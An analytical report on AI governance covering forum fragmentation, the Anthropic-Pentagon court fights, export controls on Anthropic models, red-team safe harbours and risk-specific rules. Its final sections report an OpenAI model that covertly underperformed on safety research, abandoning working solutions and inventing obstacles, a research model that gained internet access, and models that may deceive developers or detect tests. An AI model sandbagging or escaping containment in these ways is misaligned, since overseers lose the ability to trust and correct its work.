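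Forum shopping, or choosing the body most likely to give the answer one wants, can help. When talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments left it and produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. States can also build their own forum, as China set out to do in July 2025 when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded 15 AI instruments and institutions by their membership and aims. They found that no established global body was both open to every state, without a test of shared values, and centred on development. In June 2026 China's proposed organization still had no budget or voting rules.

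Forum shopping takes a different form between norms, standards and laws. A company can't choose to follow a norm instead of a law, but if it expects to lose in a legislature, it can propose that a standards committee settle the question. It may win more easily there, since its engineers are more likely to take part than its critics are.

The efficiency argument against rival treaties applies only partly to norms, standards and laws, which duplicate each other less because a conference, a standards body and a parliament have different jobs. But anyone who wants to influence all three has to attend all three, and a small charity may have the resources for only one. More forums don't guarantee wider participation either. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven wealthy G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined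 none.

Coordination problems also occur between levels, and the environmental record suggests they can last for decades. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to amend the treaty. A shared institution might have noticed the problem sooner, but separate bodies can also coordinate by referring to one another. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes one way to do this, in which some documents serve as "anchors" and others build on them, which keeps the whole coherent without making every text the same.

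The argument about political power applies least here. A central organisation for AI would gain authority that no international body now has, but within a country the law already outranks norms and standards, so merging the three would not make it stronger. The chilling effect does have a parallel within a country, though. A researcher who remembers the German programmer's fine may decide not to look for security weaknesses, even if lawmakers never meant to discourage that.

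Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than many small ones, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The same caution applies to norms, ethical standards and laws, where it is safer to link two rules after both have worked for a while than to link them from the start.

### Gaps, blame, crowded forums and delay

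When several groups make rules, each can assume that another has dealt with a problem. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues wrote that no part of international law clearly covered cyberwarfare with AI or high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Six years later, Chesterman still considered the lack of firm limits on uncontrollable AI to be the main gap in global rules. Such gaps remain even though many institutions work on AI. Guey and colleagues cite a survey that counted more than a hundred and found little division of labour among them.

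A single rule-maker would leave gaps too, as the European Commission did when its first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose models. The better remedy is to have someone look for gaps. Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD or a UN coordinating board could regularly review whether the various bodies contradict one another, support one another and take up new problems on their own. The reviewer would need access to the bodies' work but no power over them. To cover norms and standards as well as laws, it would also have to read company policies and follow community norms, which are harder to find than treaties.

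Having several levels of governance can also let organizations pass blame to one another. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends customers' savings to a fraudster. The bank says its system met the standard, the standards committee says the standard was voluntary, and the regulator says it relied on the experts who wrote the standard. Each answer is partly true, and the customers don't know whom to hold responsible.

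Worse, people may check less carefully if they know somebody else will check too. In the earlier example, if the company and the regulator both relaxed until each missed 45% of dangerous models, the two tests together would let through about 20%, which is no better than one careful test.

Each party should be fully responsible for its own part, so that another's approval is no excuse. Courts have long taken this approach. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most of the industry didn't supply them either. The court considered the industry's norm but did not treat it as decisive. The EU's presumption of conformity goes partly in the other direction, because it shifts the burden of proof to the regulator.

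Dividing decisions among many forums can also make capture easier, because a small group struggles to watch them all while a company with a large policy staff can send someone to every meeting. Companies can choose which forums to focus on, too. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give the UN's Internet Governance Forum the same priority.

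Supporters of independence can reply that a company that attends every meeting doesn't necessarily win every vote. That is true if the bodies have different members and funders, but the reply is weak if the same few firms supply the experts everywhere, as the record of the frontier safety laws suggests they often do. Public money for other participants would help more than merging the forums. The EU already helps fund ANEC, the consumer group that worked on the first AI Act standard, and governments could do the same for academics and small charities.

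The last objection is that companies use voluntary rules to delay legislation. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Trade groups' resistance to SB 53 fits that description. A voluntary code can help them by making a problem seem under control, so that legislators turn to other issues. More than three years after companies made their promises to the White House, Congress has not turned them into law. In 2026 the Trump administration arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, but Chesterman points out that companies take part voluntarily and the benchmarking process is classified, so the public can't judge how strict it is.

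It is hard to prove that a voluntary rule delayed a law, since nobody knows what legislators would have done without it. In some cases, soft commitments came first and helped. Chesterman writes that human rights norms grew in the twentieth century largely because states began with undemanding commitments that many would accept. SB 53 likewise built on frameworks that companies had already written. Ostrom's point about climate treaties also applies here, since a country that waits for a perfect law has no protection in the meantime.

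A legislature could make delay less attractive by passing a law that takes effect in, say, two years unless an independent review finds that companies' own rules have met a stated target, such as outside testing of every frontier model. Companies would then have a reason to make their rules work, and the public would know when the voluntary period was due to end. Legislators could still move the date, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

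## What should happen when ethics and law contradict each other?

When groups write their rules separately, the rules will sometimes contradict one another. To resolve a contradiction, either people follow the law against their ethical judgement, or legislators and judges change the law.

Ethics and law often differ without contradicting each other. If a law permits something that an ethical code forbids, a person can satisfy both by not doing it. The hard cases are those where the law requires what ethics forbids, or forbids what ethics requires.

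### Ethics beyond the law and ethics against it

In *Soft ethics, the governance of the digital*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2018) distinguished two ways ethics relates to law. Hard ethics comes before legislation and helps shape it. It concerns what the law ought to be, so its demands hold even when they conflict with the law. Floridi's example is Rosa Parks, who broke the law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics applies once a company has complied with the law, and covers what more it should do within the law's limits, such as paying employees more than the legal minimum.

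A company whose safety policy goes further than California's SB 53 is practising what Floridi calls soft ethics, and can't break the law by doing so. But soft ethics assumes that the law is morally acceptable. Where it isn't, hard ethics applies, which can challenge the law itself. Floridi's distinction doesn't settle who may declare a law unacceptable, and the officials who defied court orders to desegregate American schools also believed that the law was wrong.

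Medicine shows why a profession might keep its norms independent of the law. The American Medical Association's code of ethics bars doctors from taking part in executions, which are legal in many states. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board announced that it could discipline doctors who helped with one, although state law required a doctor to be present. The state's Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2009. The board could no longer punish doctors for taking part, but the profession kept its norm, and a doctor who refuses can still point to it. If the code changed to match each new statute, it would not support that doctor or alert legislators to the profession's objections.

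The opposing argument is that voters can remove a government that makes a bad decision about war or policing, but not a company's chief executive. Companies also have different values, so people who welcome one firm's refusal to help with surveillance may dislike another's refusal to help defend an ally. In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic fought over these arguments in two courts.

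### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but still refused to let the Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding each strike.

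The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the reasons that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in emails to the Department. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI system could use such records to follow millions of people instead of the few an analyst can follow.

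On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

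Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

The Department's best argument was about reliability. A commander needs to know that a system will work during an operation, and Under Secretary Emil Michael feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude if the company disapproved. Michael said that in December company leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First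 Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it had no means of interfering. Once the Department installs a model, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and its two limits were contractual promises that it could not enforce technically. Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to the operation in question, and had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

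| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The bans announced on 27 February and the designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk under that law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
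| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes, and the government had no evidence of one | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Right to a hearing | Officials should have heard the company first | Hearing it afterwards was enough, because the Department needed to act quickly |
| Outcome | Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation and found the wider bans unlawful | By two votes to one, the designation stands |

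The courts disagreed less about Anthropic's motives than the outcomes suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law and accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". They held that only the company's actions counted under the 2018 law. But the two courts contradicted each other on whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech.

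The appeals court's view of the technology was partly reasonable. Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Department can't use an old version forever. However, the Department tests every new version before approving it and may catch an unwelcome refusal, although a test could miss one that appears only in combat. The majority decided that Hegseth could choose a clean break instead of examining each use of Claude.

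The same reasoning could apply beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now designate a software supplier merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover subversion and deception. She objected that a contractor who openly enforces a restriction must now accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

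The designation under the 2018 law was still in force in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). In March, the Department had ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, and by 11 September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The ruling doesn't stop the rest of the federal government from using Claude, and several agencies have worked with Anthropic on its Mythos models.

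### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the US government and Anthropic took opposite positions on how cautious to be with the company's AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

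The order followed a report from an Amazon researcher, which Amazon's chief executive passed to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that rival models could do the same. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

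Lutnick relied on export law, which Congress designed mainly for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, called this use of the law unprecedented. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

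The order ended before a court could settle the matter. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke these commitments.

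Anthropic obeyed this order within hours but had refused Hegseth's demand. The difference is defensible, because Lutnick's letter was a legal command, whereas Hegseth wanted the company to sign a contract. Anthropic still objected to the order publicly, and wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

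The government's defenders can argue that waiting for such a statute would have left a possible weapon online. Speed was an advantage, and the order was temporary. But officials made the decision in a private letter, using evidence the public couldn't examine. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a series of such decisions can come to work like a rule that no one drafted or debated.

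### When rules deter the people who look for flaws

A security researcher who saw the work behind the Amazon report told reporters that it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. If one finding can make a product unavailable to every customer, companies have a new reason to discourage outsiders from testing their models, which many already did through their terms of service.

A tester has to ask a chatbot how to make a poison to find out whether it will explain, but the terms of service usually forbid the question. The company's software can't easily tell the tester from a poisoner, so it may suspend the account. A tester who gets past a safeguard may also worry about a lawsuit. The community norm of reporting flaws privately, which software makers came to accept over two decades, doesn't help someone who is afraid to look for flaws.

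*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for people who test AI models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses (red teaming). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue testers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects them from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended users a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

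Companies object that criminals will claim to be researchers. This objection is weak against the legal promise, because a criminal who uses or sells a jailbreak breaks the conditions and loses the protection. It is stronger against the technical promise, because a company that leaves an account open can't undo the resulting harm. Vetting reduces that risk, but it may also exclude independent testers without university backing.

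Adoption has been partial. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid selected outsiders to find jailbreaks, but companies that choose their testers also decide what those testers look for. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. Clients that adopt it treat good-faith testing as authorised, agree not to sue and waive terms of service that would prohibit the work. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose models calls on signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow the company's disclosure policy and don't misuse their access.

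The American government has done less for AI testers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not help someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that their main obstacles, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' control over their own services. If so, changing copyright law would achieve little unless the companies also changed their terms.

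### Four ways to settle a conflict

Courts can decide whether an official has exceeded the law, as Lin did when she struck down a ban covering contractors' unrelated business. But courts are slow, and judges can only apply the statute that Congress wrote. Anthropic sued in March and had two conflicting rulings by late September. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, because it did not want judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. By the time the court issued its final ruling, the Department was already moving to other suppliers.

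A contract can settle more in advance. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its agreements with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The Department therefore seems able to accept limits close to those it punished Anthropic for keeping. However, the wording of OpenAI's deal may leave the Department more freedom, and Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. A better contract would name someone to interpret the limits in a dispute, so that nobody has to call the company during an operation. But private agreements vary by supplier, and the public has no vote on them.

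Legislators are best placed to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, since neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive should decide that alone. OpenAI says it supports laws on the highest-risk military uses. Congress could also state whether a supplier must act deceptively before the government can call it a supply chain risk, and when officials may suspend a model. Until Congress acts, companies and officials will keep arguing over laws written for other purposes.

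Conscientious refusal remains an option when the law is silent or wrong. It is easiest to defend when a company refuses openly, withdraws only its own work and helps the customer change supplier, as Anthropic offered to do. A company that secretly trained its model to fail would deserve the label that Hegseth applied. A company must also be able to afford to refuse. The appeals judges noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A small firm with one large government customer might have had to give in.

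Lin and Thayer disagree about her ruling, but Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. A workable rule follows from these concessions: a company may refuse to supply the government, the government may stop buying from it, and any further penalty requires evidence of sabotage or deceit. The rule would be harder to defend if only one company could supply what the military needed, because its refusal would then be close to a veto. By Hegseth's own account, the Department had many other vendors to choose from in February.

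## Which kind of rule suits which risk?

In the disputes over Anthropic's models, officials applied procurement and export laws to dangers that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote them. A norm or a company policy can suit a risk just as badly. Five tests help decide which level should lead on a particular risk and which should play a supporting role.

### Five tests

1. Can legislators describe the harm in advance? People can obey a ban on publishing nude pictures of someone without consent, because they know what it covers. They can't obey a ban on "unsafe models" while experts disagree about which models are unsafe.
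2. Can the authorities identify a wrongdoer? Punishment works on people whom the police can find and who fear prison. Otherwise the rule has to bind somebody earlier in the chain, such as a supplier with an address and a business to lose.
3. Can outsiders check compliance? A regulator can see whether a website has removed a picture. If nobody outside a company can tell good work from a good description of it, a legal duty may produce only paperwork, and colleagues who see the work may enforce a norm better.
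4. How fast does good practice change? Consent means much the same as it did ten years ago, so a statute can define it. Methods of testing a model can go out of date in months, so they belong in a document that engineers can revise.
5. Is one defector enough to cause the harm? Norms and voluntary standards bind only the willing. That matters little if an unwilling company does a small share of the damage, and a great deal if it can do all of it.

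The defector test is partly arithmetic. Suppose ten developers accept a norm against publicly releasing models with dangerous hacking skills, and each has a 90% chance of following it for a year, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten follow it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one developer breaks it in roughly two years out of three. With twenty developers, the chance that all comply falls to about 12%.

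Whether a 35% chance that all ten developers comply is a failure depends on the risk. If each developer would otherwise cause a tenth of the harm, the norm prevents 90% of it, because on average only one in ten breaks the norm. That is an excellent result for a rule with no legal force. If a single breach is enough to cause all the harm, the norm prevents it only 35% of the time. A law with serious penalties might raise each developer's chance of complying to 99%, and all ten would comply 90% of the time.

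Real developers also watch one another, so their choices aren't independent. If all ten acted together, they would all keep the norm 90% of the time and all break it the other 10%. Companies that say they can't hold back while a rival races ahead are describing a similar dependence.

| Test | Sexual deepfakes | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can legislators describe the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in outline |
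| Can the authorities identify a wrongdoer? | Often | Seldom in time | Seldom before an attack | There may be none |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Yes, for removal | Partly | Yes, with test orders | Poorly |
| How fast does good practice change? | Slowly | Within months | Over a few years | Within months |
| Is one defector enough? | No | Sometimes | Yes | Possibly |

### Sexual deepfakes

The main rules against sexual deepfakes made without consent are laws. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without that person's consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The Act exempts matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison,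 or three when the victim is a minor.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who sent women real and AI-generated sexual images of themselves and threatened to send more to their families. One victim went to the police, who questioned him two days later. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). The sentence also covers cyberstalking and obscene images of children; the deepfake offence alone carries at most two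 years.

Prosecutors have also gone after large distributors. Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, counted three federal prosecutions by July and two seized websites, which Italian authorities had told the government about. In September the New York prosecutor Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of twelve more sites, which showed the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). At least 45 states have their own laws.

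The total is small compared with the spread of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. They had reached 483 million downloads by April 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). A download isn't a crime, so the two figures can't show how often offenders are punished. But Beck doubts that the Act will do much about the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures, and experts say in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that these prosecutions are becoming harder.

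The crime covers publishing a deepfake or threatening to, but not making one, and it applies only to convincing fakes. One of Strahler's victims could tell that some of the pictures were false because they looked glossy and the body didn't resemble hers. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide which of his pictures met the definition. A later defendant could argue that a crude fake is legal, although it may humiliate the victim just as much when her colleagues receive it.

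The removal rule relies on the victim to find the picture and request its removal. A platform only has to look for identical copies, so a cropped version may stay up. Because the Act also protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith, a cautious platform will delete anything doubtful, which worries civil liberties groups.

Voluntary standards can fill part of the gap. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked platforms to consider using hashes, short codes computed from a picture that let a platform recognise it when someone uploads it again. He also suggested sharing the codes with two organisations that help victims, so that other sites can recognise a picture that one site has removed. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* treats this as a request that goes beyond the statute. The EU's requirement to mark AI-generated images helps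 less here, because labelling a nude picture as fake doesn't undo the humiliation.

The Act doesn't ban the tools either. When the FTC sent warning letters to twelve nudify sites in May, it objected that they gave victims no way to request removal. This Act would not stop a site from selling its service if it added a working form and honoured the requests. Minnesota has tried to ban the technology itself, and in July Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt thinks these apps deserve shunning but calls the ban far too broad, and argues that a badly drafted law doesn't help norms to form. He may be right about the drafting, but shunning alone hasn't stopped the apps from spreading.

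A norm among toolmakers would fail the defector test anyway, because a user needs only one tool that will do what he asks. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, reported that Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. It makes more sense to press the few companies that many apps depend on. In July San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. If each store independently enforced a ban on these apps 90% of the time, both would enforce it 81% of the time, whereas ten equally reliable developers would all comply only about 35% of the time. People could still reach the tools through a web browser.

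### Cyberattacks

Company policies currently play the leading role in preventing cyberattacks. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, but attackers are often abroad or anonymous, and the police seldom find them before they do damage. Criminal law is even less suited to cases where an AI agent breaks in without anyone intending it, as may have happened at Hugging Face in July. Developers therefore try to control who can use the most capable models.

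Anthropic has done this since April 2026 with its Mythos model, which it first gave only to selected organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it opened a larger scheme in October with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

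The scheme vets users because a defender and an attacker may send a model the same request. Anthropic's models normally come with classifiers, programs that screen requests and block those that look dangerous. Professionals who pass the vetting get versions that block less. The independent developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the scheme, thought the restriction was necessary because software makers needed time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

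Anthropic revised the rules twice in six months, faster than most legislatures could. But Anthropic also decides who qualifies, so a hospital's security team may depend on a private company's judgement for access to the best defensive tools. Outsiders can't readily check whether the vetting is fair or keeps criminals out.

A single competitor could also undo the restriction by publishing the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers would use that one and nobody could recall the copies. But the restriction has to last only until defenders have fixed the worst flaws. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of keeping a norm for a year, and the risk of a breach is spread evenly over the year, there is about a 77% chance that all ten will keep it for three months. So even a norm that is too weak to last can give defenders a head start. The value of that head start depends on how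 quickly flaws are fixed, and so far they have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found.

Legislators could require restricted release, but they would have to define which models it applies to. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, warn against rules aimed at general-purpose models as such. The same model may write children's stories and legal documents, and these uses share little beyond technical features, such as the amount of computation used in training, which are poor indicators of danger. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and effects, and looking for controls along the whole "risk chain" that leads to a harm.

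For cyberattacks, that chain includes the companies that write and run vulnerable software, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires software makers to handle flaws. This advice is good but incomplete. A law on secure software protects people whichever model attackers use, but it takes years to have an effect, and a powerful new model can be dangerous on the day of its release.

### Biological weapons

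Orders for synthetic DNA are an unusually good place to check for attempts to make biological weapons. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code will probably need to order this DNA from a specialised company, which can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. The check works whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot, a model with published weights or a textbook.

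Gene synthesis companies began screening orders without a law requiring it. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which wrote a common screening protocol and estimates that its members hold about 80% of the world's capacity. That is respectable coverage for a voluntary standard, but a buyer with bad intentions needs only one company outside the consortium.

The legal duty is still weak. The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Even the 2024 framework would not have covered privately funded buyers.

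The European Commission included a duty to screen DNA orders in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, and early in 2026 the American senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for sellers. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. Without a binding rule, a seller that ships DNA without checking the order generally breaks no law, although making a biological weapon is a serious crime.

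Tests of the voluntary system have been discouraging. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported in 2024 that MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. The experiment involved one kind of order at one time, so it can't measure how often screening works in general, but it does show how demanding the defector test is here. If each of 38 suppliers independently had a 90% chance of refusing such an order, all of them would refuse about 2% of the time.

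AI is also making the lists of dangerous sequences less reliable. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After the software's makers improved it, it still missed about 3% of the versions that the researchers predicted, using computers, were most likely to work. They did not make the proteins.

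Law should lead on this risk. Legislators can describe the duty, inspectors can check compliance by placing test orders, and one careless supplier may be enough to allow a catastrophe. A law would also protect careful suppliers, who now pay for screening and risk losing customers to cheaper rivals that skip it. The list of sequences and the software should remain in a standard that experts can update, much as the law on software flaws leaves the deadline for publication to researchers. Developers' safety frameworks add a second check by requiring tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, but someone using a model that escaped those tests would still need to obtain the DNA.

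### Loss of control

Loss of control does badly on nearly every test. Legislators can describe the outcome, but nobody can list the behaviours that would lead to it. A court can't punish a model, and its developer may have taken every precaution known at the time.

Checking compliance is the hardest part. To test a program that ranks job applicants, someone can run it on 1,000 past applicants whose results are known. Wang and colleagues point out that such a test has a clear target, covers a limited set of uses and gives the same answer when someone else repeats it. A test of whether a general model will deceive its developers has none of these advantages. The model might face an unlimited number of situations, its behaviour can change with the tools it has, and it may behave well because it detects the test.

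*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) catalogues what governments and outside experts cannot yet do reliably, including evaluating a model's properties, giving outsiders access without exposing secrets, and making audits verifiable. For example, an auditor who approves a model needs a way to confirm that the company then runs the same model. Reuel and colleagues don't claim that all these problems can be solved, and they warn against treating political choices as engineering tasks.

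For now, developers' own practices are ahead of the law. Their staff and a few outside groups design the evaluations, learn from failures and revise their methods every few months. If lawmakers set a pass mark today, they would probably choose the wrong test. Yet the defector test still favours law, because one reckless developer may be enough to cause the harm.

Legislators can avoid this conflict by requiring things that will be useful whatever the science concludes. For example, a law can require developers to keep records of what their models do, report dangerous incidents, let outside experts work inside the company, and show that they can stop a model. An inspector can check each of these without knowing how likely loss of control is.

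Existing laws do some of this. California's law requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and Illinois requires an outside evaluator. But California requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt, or if the model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. An escape that harms nobody may go unreported, although investigators in other industries learn the most from near misses.

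Procedural duties can produce documents without improving safety, as the length of some companies' frameworks suggests, so it matters which procedures the law requires. Outsiders learn from a published policy only what the company wants to say, but with records and inside access they can also discover what it missed or would prefer to leave out. Lawmakers will need that knowledge to write a stricter law.

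### Are near-term misuse and long-term safety separate problems?

Deepfakes and cyberattacks are already happening, while large-scale loss of control has not happened. People who work on present harms have sometimes seen the long-term danger as a distraction, and people who worry about catastrophe have sometimes seen present harms as minor. If the two groups are working on different problems, those problems may need different rules.

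Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 research papers on AI safety and concluded that the split between present and future risks may be too simple. Much of the work concerned practical problems, above all models that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. Some ideas, such as resistance to hostile inputs and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it), mattered for both present and future systems. The review probably understates interest in long-term risk, because it relied mainly on peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and left out most of what companies and online forums publish. It also covers research topics, not regulation, and problems described in the same terms can still need different regulators.

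Two events at OpenAI in autumn 2026 test this more directly. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually try to break out of containment so that staff can find weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

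These measures would also help with misuse. A stop order is as useful against a criminal who has taken control of a model as against a model acting on its own, and an isolated training system is harder to steal from. Inspectors could check several of them without a theory of loss of control, for instance by ordering a drill and timing it. A duty to report such an incident would also give authorities the same useful information in both cases. The pause was voluntary, and OpenAI decided when to end it.

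The second event is much harder to fit into rules about misuse. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when they were presented as making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

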